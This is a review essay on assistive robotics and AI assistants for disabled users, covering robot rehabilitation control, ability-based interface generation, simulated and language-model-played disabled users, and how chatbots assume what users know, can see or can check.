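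This is one expert's recollection, not a systematic search. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer had themselves cited two studies of the Lokomat robot in which people with long-standing effects of stroke improved more with therapists' help than with the robot's. Even if only two such trials exist, their small number does not show that slacking is harmless, because many robots already have features to prevent it. The Lokomat results also do not show that slacking was to blame. Secoli and colleagues point out that the robot may have given patients the wrong sensations, or too little variety in their steps.

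Other trials cast doubt on the idea that more effort is always better. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer describe one in which stroke patients practised reaching with a robot that either assisted or resisted them. Both groups improved, with no significant difference between them. In a study of a hand robot, people who received more assistance improved more than those who did some of their practice unassisted. The robot gave people time to try each movement before it helped, which may have kept them involved.

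These results support having patients take part when they can. They give much less support to any particular forgetting rate, or to the idea that a patient who carries 55% of an arm's weight will recover better than one who carries 43%.

The right amount of help also depends on the stage of recovery. *Review on Patient-Cooperative Control Strategies for Upper-Limb Rehabilitation Exoskeletons* (Dalla Gasperina, Roveda and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes training in which the robot moves the arm, shares the movement with the patient, leaves it to the patient, or resists it. In the first weeks after a stroke, a patient may be barely able to move the arm, and a robot that moves it for them can help prevent stiffness and preserve its range of motion. As strength returns, the same help could leave the patient too little to do.

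### When the person wants the task done

Outside therapy, people often want help so that they can do less. Leconte and Ronsse mention their group's earlier robots for healthy users, which reduced the energy people spent on rhythmic movements, evidence that the robots worked.

A controller designed for therapy could be unsuitable for a feeding robot. If the robot had a forgetting term, it would give less help whenever the meal was going well, until the user had to lift the fork themselves to eat. Someone who finds it slow and tiring to eat with a manually controlled arm might reasonably prefer to save their energy for something else. Many users want control over a meal, but that doesn't mean they want to do the physical work, since they can decide what to eat and when without lifting anything.

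Therapy and daily life overlap because everyday tasks are also practice. Casadio and colleagues describe a computer model in which people choose which arm to use after a stroke. If they use the weak arm often enough, its recovery sustains itself, but below a certain level they use it less and less. *Constraint-induced therapy* restricts the good hand so that everyday tasks exercise the weak one. Participants in a major trial that Reinkensmeyer discusses wore a mitt on the good hand for 90% of their waking hours and trained for up to six hours a day. For someone who still hopes to regain movement, a robot that does every household task could remove hours of useful practice.

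Few people can keep up that much training, as Reinkensmeyer acknowledges, and some will prefer an easier day to a small chance of a stronger arm. A robot cannot tell this from how hard they push. It could ask whether they want to practise or just get the task done, and let them change their mind halfway through a meal if the arm gets tired.

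## How well do models and simulations represent disabled people?

Designers need someone to build a robot for and test it on before it reaches its user. If they have no disabled person to work with, they may rely on a description of a diagnosis, a simulated body, a student with a strapped elbow, or a language model told to act as a disabled person. All of these are capability models, and any of them can differ from the person who ends up using the device.

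### Diagnosis or measurement

Two people with the same diagnosis may need quite different help. *Automatically Generating User Interfaces Adapted to Users’ Motor And Vision Capabilities* (Gajos, Wobbrock and Weld, 2007) measured how eight people pointed at targets on a screen. Two of them had incomplete tetraplegia, a partial loss of movement in all four limbs, from a spinal cord injury. One moved the pointer with his head and slowed sharply when a target was more than 650 pixels away, because he could not reach it in a single turn. The other used a trackball, and his times improved much faster once targets were larger than 25 pixels. The first man would benefit from targets that are close together and the second from large ones. This difference could not be predicted from their diagnosis, and part of it may come from their devices.

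*Ability-based design* makes a system adapt to what a person can do in a particular situation. In *Ability-Based Design*, Wobbrock, Gajos and colleagues (2018) ask designers to look for a product's "ability assumptions". Their example is an information screen at the University of Washington with the instruction "just touch the screen". To do that, a visitor has to raise an arm, extend one finger, land on the target and lift off without sliding.

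They also retell a story about designing for the average person. After the Second World War, the US Air Force measured 4,063 pilots to build cockpits that would fit the average one. Gilbert Daniels, a scientist, looked for pilots who were near the average on all ten of the most important measurements and found none. Arithmetic makes this less surprising. If half of all pilots were near the average on each measurement, and the measurements were unrelated, only about four of the 4,063 would be near it on all ten.

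For years, ability-based design had no clear account of what an ability is. In *Characterizing “Motor Ability” for Ability-Based Design*, Mitchell and Wobbrock (2024) propose describing motor ability in terms of the user, the task and the context. They also point out that doctors diagnose by comparing measurements with a normal range, while designers can use the measurements themselves. On a common stroke assessment, for example, a patient who can partly perform a movement scores 1 out of 2. That score helps a clinician follow recovery, but a designer can't use it to decide how large to make a button.

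### How SUPPLE fits an interface to a person

SUPPLE is a program that generates on-screen interfaces, and Gajos and colleagues extended it to use measurements of each person's movement. The usual model of pointing is *Fitts' law*, which predicts the time T needed to reach a target of width W at distance D:

$$T=a+b\log_2\left(\frac{D}{W}+1\right)$$

The constants a and b in Fitts' law differ from person to person. The law predicts that a 10-pixel target 150 pixels away takes as long to reach as a 40-pixel target 600 pixels away, because the ratio of distance to width is the same. This was badly wrong for a participant who used an eye tracker, who struggled with the smallest targets but was little affected by distance. Fitts' law explained only 14% of the variation in their times.

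The program therefore builds a separate model for each user. In a test lasting 20 to 40 minutes, participants pointed at 387 to 572 targets of different sizes, distances and directions. The program then tried all 127 combinations of seven possible predictors, such as distance, width and their logarithms, and kept the simplest one that performed within 1% of the best. For the six participants who had impairments or used unusual devices, the personal models explained 71% of the variation on average, compared with 51% for Fitts' law.

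The test also covered dragging and repeated clicks. The eye-tracker user could not drag, so the program treated dragging as taking an extremely long time. As a result, its search tends to avoid controls that require dragging, such as sliders.

The program starts with a list of what the interface must contain and a description of how people typically use it. It then searches the controls and layouts that fit the screen for the combination with the lowest predicted movement time. Suppose a volume control could be a slider or a row of buttons, and the buttons would enlarge the window and lengthen five other movements. For someone who clicks in 0.8 seconds and drags in 1.2, the slider takes 1.2 seconds. The buttons take 0.8 seconds plus 0.1 for each of the five other movements, or 1.3, so the program chooses the slider. For someone who clicks in 1.5 seconds, drags in 6 and takes 0.2 seconds longer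 on each of the other movements, the buttons take 2.5 seconds and the slider takes 6, so the program chooses the buttons.

In a preliminary study, one woman completed tasks that she could not do with the standard interface. The other participants saved 20% of their time on average, with results ranging from 3% slower to 43% faster. *Improving the performance of motor-impaired users with automatically-generated, ability-based interfaces* (2008) reported a larger study of eleven people with motor impairments and six without. Those with impairments were 26.4% faster and made 73% fewer errors with interfaces based on their measured abilities than with the manufacturers' defaults. They also found the ability-based interfaces less tiring.

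This is some of the best evidence that measuring a person's abilities leads to better help, because the people who took the test also used the result. But the program measured them only once, so it would miss later changes in their abilities. It also optimises only movement, and the 2007 version did not address typing, blindness or cognitive impairments.

### Simulated users who adapt

People often change how they work to suit their limits, and a model that leaves this out will underestimate them. *Computational rationality* models users by looking for the best strategy a person could adopt, given their abilities and the device they are using. *Ability-based optimization of touchscreen interactions* (Sarcar, Jokinen and colleagues, 2018) applies this approach to typing on a phone. The simulated user chooses how fast to type and how often to stop and check for mistakes.

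Suppose each letter takes one second to type and each check takes two, and a mistake means retyping everything since the last check. Someone who mistypes 5% of letters is fastest when checking after every five, at about 1.8 seconds per correct letter. Someone who mistypes 40% is fastest when checking after every letter, at 5 seconds per correct letter. A model that assumed the second person checked only every five letters would predict 18 seconds per correct letter.

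Sarcar and colleagues represent three impairments by changing numbers in this model. For tremor, they set how widely a finger's landing points spread when the person is being as careful as possible to about 2 cm, compared with 0.01 cm for a healthy adult. For dyslexia, they double the time it takes to read a word. For memory loss, they can change how long it takes to recall something, how much practice it takes to learn, and how easily memories come to mind in general. These values come from published research or, for the "hypothetical" dyslexic user, from an assumption.

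A program tried every keyboard in a set of possible designs. For people with tremor, it chose large buttons with three letters each and a list of predicted words. Two people with diagnosed essential tremor, a man of 69 and a woman of 67, compared this keyboard with an ordinary one by typing the same sentence repeatedly for ten minutes.

| | Words per minute, ordinary keyboard | Words per minute, new keyboard | Errors, ordinary | Errors, new |
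|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | 1.9 | 2.2 | 60% | 5% or 0.1% |
| Man | 8.0 | 2.8 | 21.6% | 6.3% |
| Woman | 6.6 | 7.5 | 7.2% | 3.2% |

The paper gives both figures for the simulated user's errors on the new keyboard. Both real users made fewer errors with it, but the man lost almost two thirds of his speed. The model had underestimated both users, predicting that they would type fewer than two words a minute on the ordinary keyboard. Sarcar and colleagues explain that they took the tremor and finger-speed settings from the literature and did not fit them to these two people. They suggest that a system could estimate the settings from each person's typing. Unfamiliarity with the new keyboard may also have affected the results, since ten minutes is little practice compared with years of using an ordinary one.

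For dyslexia, the program chose a short list of predicted words, which lets users avoid some proofreading. It predicted an increase from 9.6 to 10.7 words per minute, but nobody with dyslexia tried the design. The paper presents no optimised keyboard for memory loss.

### Simulated bodies and enacted impairments

Robots that feed or dress people can injure them, so researchers often train these robots on simulated bodies first. Assistive Gym, a physics simulator for such tasks, represents impairments by weakening a simulated person's joints, limiting their range of motion or adding a tremor. RCareWorld, a later simulator, includes models of care recipients with limited mobility, caregivers, and homes of varying accessibility.

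Weakening a simulated joint captures only a small part of living with weakness. If a healthy elbow can produce a turning force of 40 newton metres, a simulator can halve that to 20, where it stays. A real person might manage 25 in the morning and 12 in the evening, or stop at 10 because it hurts. They might lean forward or use a shoulder to make up for the elbow. The handover robot misread this kind of compensation when it rated a man's healthy elbow as impaired.

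Simulated bodies also lack experience with their own equipment. Six of the eight people in Gajos and colleagues' first study brought the input devices they used every day. Mitchell and Wobbrock cite researchers who studied the skills that blind and partially sighted people develop for everyday tasks, and who think ability-based systems should count those skills as abilities. A robot trained on bodies without such skills may take over tasks that its user already does well.

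Researchers can simulate impairments by giving non-disabled volunteers a harness, a weight or an awkward joystick. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes plans for software that would imitate a motor impairment by adding noise to ordinary mouse movements, so that researchers can test early prototypes more easily.

Simulating a disability by restricting non-disabled volunteers is a reasonable first test. Volunteers can pull away if the robot moves the wrong way. Disabled people, whom researchers already find hard to recruit, don't have to spend their time on prototypes that barely work. Researchers also know exactly what limit they have imposed, so they can check whether the robot estimates it correctly.

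But a volunteer in a harness has had the limitation for only a few minutes, which is too little time to find better ways of moving, so they may do worse than someone who has lived with a similar limit for years. They may also do better, since they have no pain or fatigue. It is hard to know in advance which effect will be larger, so a successful test with volunteers can't replace one with the intended users.

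Critics also object to simulations that aim to show non-disabled people what disability is like. *NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument that these exercises reinforce stereotypes and leave out the everyday barriers disabled people face. It also cites a more favourable view, that simulations can teach more effectively if they present disability as a mismatch between people and their surroundings.

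Their own program follows this idea. It lets non-autistic people chat with Julia, a language-model character who is direct and takes words literally. If a user's question is ambiguous, Julia asks for clarification, and the program explains how the user could have been clearer. A board of autistic advisers reviewed the scenarios and gave feedback throughout development.

Twelve non-autistic people tried it, and afterwards all of them described autism as a social difference that others need to understand. Most also thought the portrayal was accurate, though they were not well placed to judge. Haroon and colleagues see this as a warning that people may readily accept misleading AI portrayals. The advisers' involvement makes this portrayal more credible, but many autistic people do not communicate like Julia.

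### Who took part in the research

The table counts participants in the main experiments described so far in which people gave input to a system or received its help. It leaves out chatbot studies, video-rating studies and clinical tests that involved no such system.

| Subject | Papers | Participants | With a reported impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring wishes, beliefs or abilities | 11 | 270 | 0 |
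| Shared control and assistive robot arms | 11 | 155 | 65 |
| Robot-assisted rehabilitation | 6 | 63 | 52 |
| Interfaces fitted to abilities | 3 | 27 | 16 |

About a quarter of the 515 participants had a reported impairment. Some people may be counted more than once because several of the rehabilitation studies come from the same research group. The most important figure is the zero in the first row, which covers the experiments on learning from people with limited control, including the students with the coffee cup and the players who misjudged a spacecraft. These participants' limits came from the equipment, the task or the experimenters, so the results do not show that a robot can learn from someone with a tremor.

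The disabled participants were also a narrow group. Researchers recruited nearly all of them because of motor impairments, many caused by spinal cord injuries or strokes. These experiments therefore provide very little evidence about people with dementia, learning disabilities or sight loss.

Most of the samples are also small. If a robot works safely with ten people, the true accident rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That calculation assumes the ten are typical of the robot's future users. Someone who can travel to a laboratory and follow instructions for an hour may have more control than many of those users.

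### Language models playing disabled people

Developers can use language models to simulate users cheaply, including for training assistants. But a model prompted to imagine being "a person with blindness" is given only a label, so it has to fill in the rest from its training.

In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) asked three models to write social media posts as disabled people. The prompts covered disability in general, autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy and depression, and each model wrote 360 posts. They compared these with 1,250 posts from six Reddit forums by people who described themselves as disabled. Software that scores the tone of words rated between 96.4% and 99.7% of each model's posts as positive and 53% of the real posts as negative.

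A second program found signs of moderate or severe depression in 47% of the real posts. It found none in the posts by GPT-4o-mini, one of the three models, even when that model was writing as someone with depression. The models often used words such as "journey", "inclusion" and "proud", while the real posts more often included "pain", "doctor", "job" and "money".

The gap comes partly from comparing different kinds of posts. The models had to introduce themselves, which encourages a cheerful tone, while people often go to a forum because they have a problem. About a sixth of the real posts came from a forum about depression. Neither set of posts is a fair sample of disabled people's lives. Still, these differences don't explain why a model told that a person has depression would leave out every sign of it.

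The same models also wrote posts as people with no stated disability, which allows a closer comparison. These posts had more words about careers, food, festivals and adventure, while the posts written as disabled people had more about struggle, strength and advocacy, and more words linked to sadness. The models therefore combined an upbeat tone with a narrow picture of disabled people's daily lives.

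Other portrayals are more openly negative. Bombieri and colleagues cite a study in which models filled in questionnaires as disabled people, and their answers described less education, lower incomes and less satisfying lives. Disabled people do have lower incomes on average, but a model that gives every simulated user the average disadvantage will misrepresent many individuals.

*Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) examined how a model portrays autistic people working with others. In each simulation, GPT-4o-mini played four students with a group assignment to finish by five o'clock. One of them was autistic, and the others knew it. Each student was the autistic one in 30 of the 120 simulations. After every conversation, the researchers asked the characters how it had gone.

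The non-autistic characters reported difficulties in 58% of conversations with an autistic partner and 43% of those with a non-autistic one. When asked about difficulties caused by their partner's autism, they reported them 35% of the time, while the autistic characters reported difficulties caused by their partner not being autistic 76% of the time. The non-autistic characters also said they treated autistic partners differently in 77% of cases, yet the autistic characters hardly noticed and rated their treatment at 9.2 out of 10.

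Park and colleagues conclude that the model portrays autistic people as socially dependent, struggling and in need of accommodation by others. They prefer the idea of the *double empathy problem*, which treats misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people as a difficulty on both sides. Several of their questions were directly about the effect of autism, which may have led the model to exaggerate. But both groups answered matching questions about difficulties and different treatment, so the wording alone does not explain why their answers differed so much. The 120 runs show that one model produces this pattern consistently, but they are not equivalent to 120 groups of people.

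More detailed instructions can help without removing the problem. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, tested a system that draws on published accounts of people with Down syndrome and lets designers choose a character's abilities and difficulties. Ten caregivers and professionals talked to the characters. They recognised many details, such as the use of picture schedules and checklists, but found the characters too cheerful and their speech too long and polished, and one participant said a character sounded like someone applying for a job.

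The system also set a maximum age of 40, because its source material covered people aged 10 to 40. Participants took this to mean that the designers expected people with Down syndrome to die young.

None of the ten had Down syndrome, and their own expectations may have been too low in places. One thought that only a "very high functioning" person could work as a waiter or in customer service, and another doubted that the people she knew could speak up well for themselves. These judgements come from experience, but caregivers, like robots, can underestimate people. Wu and colleagues call for people with Down syndrome to be more closely involved in creating the characters.

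Zhang, Zhu and colleagues try to control an impairment more precisely. In *Beyond Prompt* (2026), they simulate patients with cognitive impairments so that clinical staff can practise talking to them. They first have a language model write pairs of instructions and replies, one impaired and one healthy. The average difference between the model's internal activity for the two gives a direction v, which they add to its activity h while it writes:

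$$h'_t=h_t+z_t\,\alpha v$$

Here α is a fixed strength. For each word or part of a word, t, the switch z is 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise. With s at 0.2, the method alters about one in five of these pieces of text. A higher s represents a more severe impairment.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, human judges ranked mild, moderate and severe versions of the simulated patients correctly 92% of the time. In conversations with a simulated therapist, they identified the intended type of impairment in 84% of cases and rated authenticity at 3.96 out of 5. But the judges were volunteers from the researchers' own group and their colleagues, trained with academic surveys and public materials. The results therefore show that the simulated patients fit a textbook description, which may be enough for a first lesson, but not that they talk like real patients.

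The resulting simulation can be crude. When the researchers applied the direction for impaired social understanding and asked the model what a symbol meant, it swore at them and refused to answer. A nurse who had practised only with a patient simulated this way might expect rudeness from someone who has just missed a hint.

The models in the Bombieri and Park studies are now old, and newer ones may have different faults. Earlier language models tended to associate disability with negative or toxic language, so the bias has already changed direction once. Developers who use these characters to train an assistant would pass on whatever bias the current model has. The assistant would practice mostly with fluent, grateful users and rarely with someone who is in pain, angry about a benefits form, or able to type only two words at a time. Real messages would make better training material, as Suh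 and colleagues found for users in general, but people who find typing hard leave fewer of them.

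## What do language-model assistants assume about their users?

The designer of a robot arm has to choose a list of possible movements or a value for β, but the developer of a chatbot usually doesn't write down any assumptions about what its users can do. Those assumptions come from training and testing. Many chatbots are trained on the choices of people who compare answers and pick the one they prefer. *KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of training rewards complete answers in a single message. The resulting assistant behaves as if its users can say what they want, take in a full answer, spot the errors and undo any mistakes.

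A tenant who asks for a summary of a lease may need to know what it would cost to leave early but not think to ask. They may not know what a break clause is or notice that the summary omits one, and they may have signed the lease by the time they find out.

### How much a user can take in

Lee and colleagues built a simulated user, KnowSim, to test whether assistants match their answers to what people already know. In one example, a doctor and a patient ask the same question about lymphoma. A dense answer about symptoms and scans suits the doctor, but the patient may lack the concepts to follow it.

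For each question, a language model breaks a reference answer into separate concepts and records which ones a person must understand first. The simulated user is unaware of each concept, struggling with it, partly familiar with it or sure of it. After every reply from the assistant, a language model labels how well the reply explained each concept, and fixed rules update the user's knowledge:

- A good explanation raises a concept by one step. A passing mention only moves it from "unaware" to "struggling".
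- Weak understanding of the earlier concepts limits how far a later one can rise.
- A reply with too many unfamiliar concepts overloads the user, who then absorbs less of each.
- The user never forgets anything during the conversation.

*Knowledge gain* is the total number of steps the user moves up. If the tenant goes from unaware to partly familiar with fixed terms, and from struggling to partly familiar with notice periods, the gain is 3. KnowSim also measures overload and how well the assistant's explanations match what the user is ready to learn. Language models told to play disabled people have no such record, so it is harder to work out why an answer failed them.

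The researchers compared KnowSim with 705 conversations between real people and assistants. They used a short test to sort participants into novice, intermediate and advanced groups. The participants discussed either competition mathematics or questions from professional fields, with assistants that differed in teaching style or in the underlying model. The researchers then checked which assistant did better on each measure, leaving out comparisons in which the participants showed little difference. KnowSim and the participants favoured the same assistant in 27 of 37 comparisons for mathematics (73%) and 26 of 35 for the professional questions (74%), where guessing would give 50%.

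KnowSim agreed with people most often for novices, in 23 of 25 comparisons, but did no better than chance for intermediate mathematics users. Three simpler simulators could produce only an overall quality rating. On that measure, KnowSim agreed with people in 17 of 22 comparisons (77%), and the best of the three agreed in 16 (73%), so tracking knowledge explicitly may not predict people's ratings much better. Its main advantage is that it can show where an explanation went wrong.

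Lee and colleagues then used KnowSim to test nine language models. The table shows the average rank of four of them across knowledge gain, overload, match and quality. Lower numbers are better.

| Model | Novice | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.25 | 4.75 | 1.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.25 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 3.25 | 5.75 | 6.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

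No model was best for all users. DeepSeek V4 taught simulated novices the most, with a gain of 15.5 steps against 13.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it also overloaded them more. The ranking for advanced users is less reliable. Simulated advanced users had little left to learn, so their gains ranged only from 0.3 to 0.7 steps across models, and KnowSim's agreement with real advanced users was just 62% on the professional questions.

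The reasons for failure also differed by the user's level. Of the concepts that assistants explained to novices, 65% were too advanced or came too fast to absorb. For advanced users, 89% of the explanations covered things they already knew.

### Guessing expertise from a question

KnowSim starts with a known level of knowledge, but a real assistant has to estimate it. *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) estimates it separately for each question, since someone may be an expert in one part of a subject and a beginner in another. The system gives a language model the text of the question and a summary of how the person typed it, including the time between keystrokes, the typing speed and the number of deletions. It also gives the model ten earlier questions, usually from the same person, each labelled with how expert the person asking it felt.

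The researchers collected 1,270 questions on chemistry, computer science and business from 40 participants, mostly students. On a scale from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert), ExPerT's estimates differed from the participants' own ratings by 0.40 on average. The best earlier method had an error of 1.16, but it was a weak baseline. About half of the questions came from self-described novices, so always guessing "novice" would have given an error of about 0.95 on the full set.

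Keystrokes contributed only a small part of the improvement. The error was 0.49 with only the wording of the question and the labelled examples. Keystrokes helped in some cases. One self-described expert asked for everything about two methods of scheduling computer tasks, which sounds like a beginner's question, but typed the technical terms quickly and without corrections.

In a follow-up study, 16 of the participants rated answers to their earlier questions. They gave an average of 3.59 out of 5 to answers that ignored their expertise, 3.98 to answers based on ExPerT's estimate and 4.01 to answers based on what they had said about themselves. They preferred the adapted answers, but asking them about their expertise worked about as well as analysing their typing. The ratings do not measure whether they learned more from the adapted answers.

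An assistant may also leave out too much when it thinks the user is an expert. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan et al., 2026) asked six language models four questions about quitting smoking. Each question began with one of twelve short self-descriptions, which varied in age and claimed expertise. The researchers ran every combination five times with an added instruction and five times without it, collecting 2,880 answers. They counted how many of seven basic kinds of fact, such as nicotine replacement and withdrawal symptoms, each answer contained.

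Without the added instruction, five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer facts than novices, while GPT-5.5 gave experts slightly more. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet, which gave experts 2.7 facts and novices 4.2. When a 40-year-old lung specialist asked how to quit smoking, one of Claude Sonnet's answers discussed the shame that health workers who smoke can feel and included only two of the seven kinds of fact.

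The self-descriptions differed in more than expertise. The lung specialist also mentioned being a "closet smoker", so the model may have been responding to the secrecy. Software counted the facts by searching for particular words, so it may have missed facts that were worded unusually. Claude's answers to experts and novices were about equally long, which is evidence against one explanation the researchers considered, that experts got the same facts in fewer words. The researchers describe a pattern across these twelve cases and do not claim that expertise caused it.

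KnowSim's rules suggest a compromise between the audit's finding that assistants give experts too few basic facts and its own finding that they give too many. A passing mention helps only someone who has never heard of the thing mentioned, but it takes up just one line. An assistant could name every important treatment to everyone, then explain the ones a person asks about. An expert can read a familiar drug name in a second, and seeing it could give an expert who had overlooked the drug a chance to quit.

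### When the user has no finished goal

An assistant can also wrongly assume that a user making a request has a settled goal. In *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue that people often work out what they want while doing a task. If someone with a vague idea for an essay asks for a draft, a chatbot that returns five polished paragraphs has chosen the argument before the person has worked it out.

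Jo and colleagues describe three ways an assistant's help can go wrong. The assistant may finish the work before the person has decided what they want. The person may be pleased at the time but worse off later, like a student who gets a set of solutions and then fails the exam. Or the assistant's first draft may shape how the person thinks about the work afterwards.

Clarifying questions only partly solve this. They can draw out a detail the user knows but left out, such as the length of the essay, but not a decision the user hasn't made. Jo and colleagues note that assistance games have the same weakness, because the person in them knows the goal from the start. The researchers would prefer an assistant that estimates which stage of the task the user has reached, shows them that estimate and lets them correct it. At an early stage it might offer several possible arguments, and only later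 write a draft.

Each extra question also takes effort, and Jo and colleagues express the choice between asking and going ahead as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}[M]+\lambda C$$

where M is the harm from a wrong guess, C is the cost of getting more information and λ is the weight the designer gives to that cost. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a draft takes the wrong direction, fixing it would take 10 minutes, and λ is 1. Going ahead then costs 3 minutes on average, so a question that takes half a minute to answer is worth asking.

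Someone who types two words a minute needs 4 minutes to write an eight-word reply. If the assistant adjusts only its estimate of reply time, it will stop asking. But the same person would also need longer to fix a bad draft. If that takes 40 minutes, going ahead without asking would take 12 minutes of their time on average, so the question is worth asking. A question they could answer with a single key would be even better.

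The evidence for the argument is thin so far. Jo and colleagues tried two existing systems on a selection of realistic requests. One often produced finished work too early, and the other tended to ask generic questions that delayed useful help. These examples do not show how often the problem occurs. The researchers also accept that many users prefer quick answers, and that slowing them down for their own good may be paternalistic. An engineer and a student can type the same mathematics problem, one to get a result and the other to learn. Similarly, one person may want a robot to feed them, while another wants to practise lifting the fork.

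Mistakes matter more when an agent can send emails or spend money. A user can delete a bad draft, but may be unable to take back an email that the agent sent before the user had decided what to say.

### Weighing the advice

Even good advice can lead to a worse decision if the user gives it the wrong weight. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, separate the value of the advice from the harm done by misusing it. For squared error, their result is

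$$\text{error alone}-\text{error with AI}=v(A\mid H)-\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta^*-\hat\delta)^2\big]$$

Here H is what the person already knows and A is the AI's advice. The first term on the right, v(A | H), is how much the advice would reduce the error if the person used it perfectly. The second is the penalty for misuse, which grows with the distance between the best possible decision δ* and the person's actual decision δ̂. If the penalty is larger than v(A | H), the person would have done better without the advice.

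Amin and colleagues focus on one kind of misuse, in which people treat advice as independent of what they already know. Suppose a tenant estimates a repair bill from four equally reliable clues and an initial guess that is as reliable as one clue. A chatbot averages two clues of the same quality, one or both of which the tenant may already have. The table shows the average squared error, scaled so that a single clue has an error of 1.

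| The chatbot's two clues | Tenant alone | Best use of the advice | Tenant treats it as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| both new to the tenant | 0.200 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| one new | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.184 |
| neither new | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.224 |

In the last row, the chatbot repeats what the tenant already knew, and the tenant takes this as confirmation. The advice has no value, so its only effect is the penalty of 0.024. In this model, advice can do net harm only if the person already has more than half of the AI's clues.

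This kind of double counting could easily happen with a chatbot, whose answer may come from the same web page the user has just read. If the chatbot named its sources and the user could open and read them, the user could notice the overlap. Amin and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances, but their own results are mathematical. Those results also rest on the assumption that the person knows how accurate the AI is. Someone who believes a fluent but invented answer may do much worse than the model predicts.

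### Checking answers without seeing

Blind users often have no cheap way to check what an assistant tells them about a picture or a place. In *Position: Assistive Agents Need Accessibility Alignment*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should treat this as a problem in how the assistant makes decisions, since a better screen or voice interface would not be enough to solve it. They identify three assumptions that fail for blind and visually impaired users:

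- *Verification*: the user can quickly check the output, often by looking at it.
- *Error tolerance*: mistakes are visible, and the user can recover by trying again.
- *Shared context*: the user and the assistant perceive the same scene.

Suppose an assistant reads the dose on a medicine label correctly 95% of the time, and a sighted user would catch nine out of ten mistakes by glancing at the bottle. The sighted user is left with an undetected error in 0.5% of readings. For a blind user with no other way to check, the figure is 5%, ten times as high. Greater accuracy would lower both figures but leave the ratio unchanged.

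Hu and colleagues therefore want developers to measure whether an assistant gets the dose right, whether it declines to answer when the label is unclear, and whether it can guide the user to a better photograph. Declining too often would also be a failure, because the user might then have to wait for a sighted volunteer or pay for a professional service.

The paper draws on 778 example tasks from 417 publications. Reading and text account for 293 of the tasks, getting around safely for 253, and objects and questions about scenes for the rest. Hu and colleagues did not run an assistant on these tasks, so the counts reflect what researchers have studied rather than how often assistants fail. They cite other people's tests to argue that more capable models alone will not solve the problem.

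*Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct of these tests. Six blind people and two with low vision tried a version of ChatGPT that could talk about live video from their phones. They used it to compare groceries, look for an umbrella and find their way around unfamiliar places, while two researchers stayed with them for safety.

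ChatGPT did well when the scene was still and the answer was in view. It correctly told one participant which of three chocolate bars had the most cocoa. It asked a blind man to tilt a label to reduce the glare, and when he didn't know how, told him to turn it away from the light. It then read the label.

ChatGPT had more trouble with moving scenes. One man asked it to tell him when the main label of a spice bottle came into view as he turned it. ChatGPT agreed, then stayed silent while he turned the bottle all the way around. Most participants asked whether it could describe things continuously, and it wrongly said it could. One woman had to ask 18 times whether it could see an umbrella. Its directions were mostly wrong or unclear, and it told another participant there was a staircase behind her when there wasn't one.

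Participants told ChatGPT that they could not see, but it never fully adapted. It asked them to check things by sight or suggested that they find a sighted person to help. Even the warning not to rely on it for navigation required sight, because it appeared briefly on the screen and a screen reader could not read it out.

Participants still found the descriptions useful alongside their hearing, hands and canes. The study had eight participants and no comparison system, so it gives no reliable failure rate, and it tested a product from late 2024. Better models may make fewer errors about what the camera shows, but they would still need to warn a user who can't see the screen.

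### Which disabilities the answers mention

Assistants also make assumptions about disabled people when someone asks for general advice. Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Left Behind?*, asked 17 language models 35 questions, such as how to make workplaces more accessible. They counted how many of nine disability categories each answer covered. Average coverage ranged from 44% of the categories for a small open model to 64% for GPT-4.1.

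GPT-4.1 covered vision in 91% of its answers and mobility in 89%, but speech in only 26%. It gave detailed advice about vision in 34% of its answers, but never about genetic and developmental conditions. An employer who followed such advice might install a ramp and buy screen-reading software but still hold every job interview by telephone, which could exclude applicants with speech disabilities.

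The researchers then gave four of the models an instruction that listed all nine categories and asked for practical advice on each where relevant. Coverage rose by only 3 to 5 percentage points. This suggests a reminder is not enough, although the 512-token limit (roughly 400 words) left little room to discuss all nine.

A high score does not necessarily mean good advice, because an answer can name all nine categories without helping anyone, and some questions may not call for all of them. GPT-4.1 helped write the questions and also scored the answers, including its own. A second model mostly agreed with its scores, but no disabled people judged whether the advice was useful. The audit is therefore better evidence of which groups the models overlook than of how well they help a particular person.

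### The risks of adapting

An assistant that ignores differences between users will serve many of them badly, but guessing at those differences can also do harm. ExPerT treats slow typing with many corrections as a possible sign of inexperience. A pharmacist with a tremor might type this way and get an answer meant for a beginner. Park and colleagues acknowledge possible bias against people with motor impairments. Examples of the pharmacist's own typing might reduce this bias, but the system has none for a first-time user, and its estimates were worse when it relied on other people's examples.

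Stereotypes about age or background can also lead an assistant to withhold information. In the smoking audit, GPT-5.5 named prescription drugs in 22% of its answers to 16-year-olds and 88% of those to 40-year-olds. Part of this difference is reasonable, since American guidance does not recommend the drugs for minors. But an assistant can name a drug and explain why it is not usually suitable at that age. The software counted drug names without distinguishing recommendations from warnings, so the figures do not show how many answers were appropriate.

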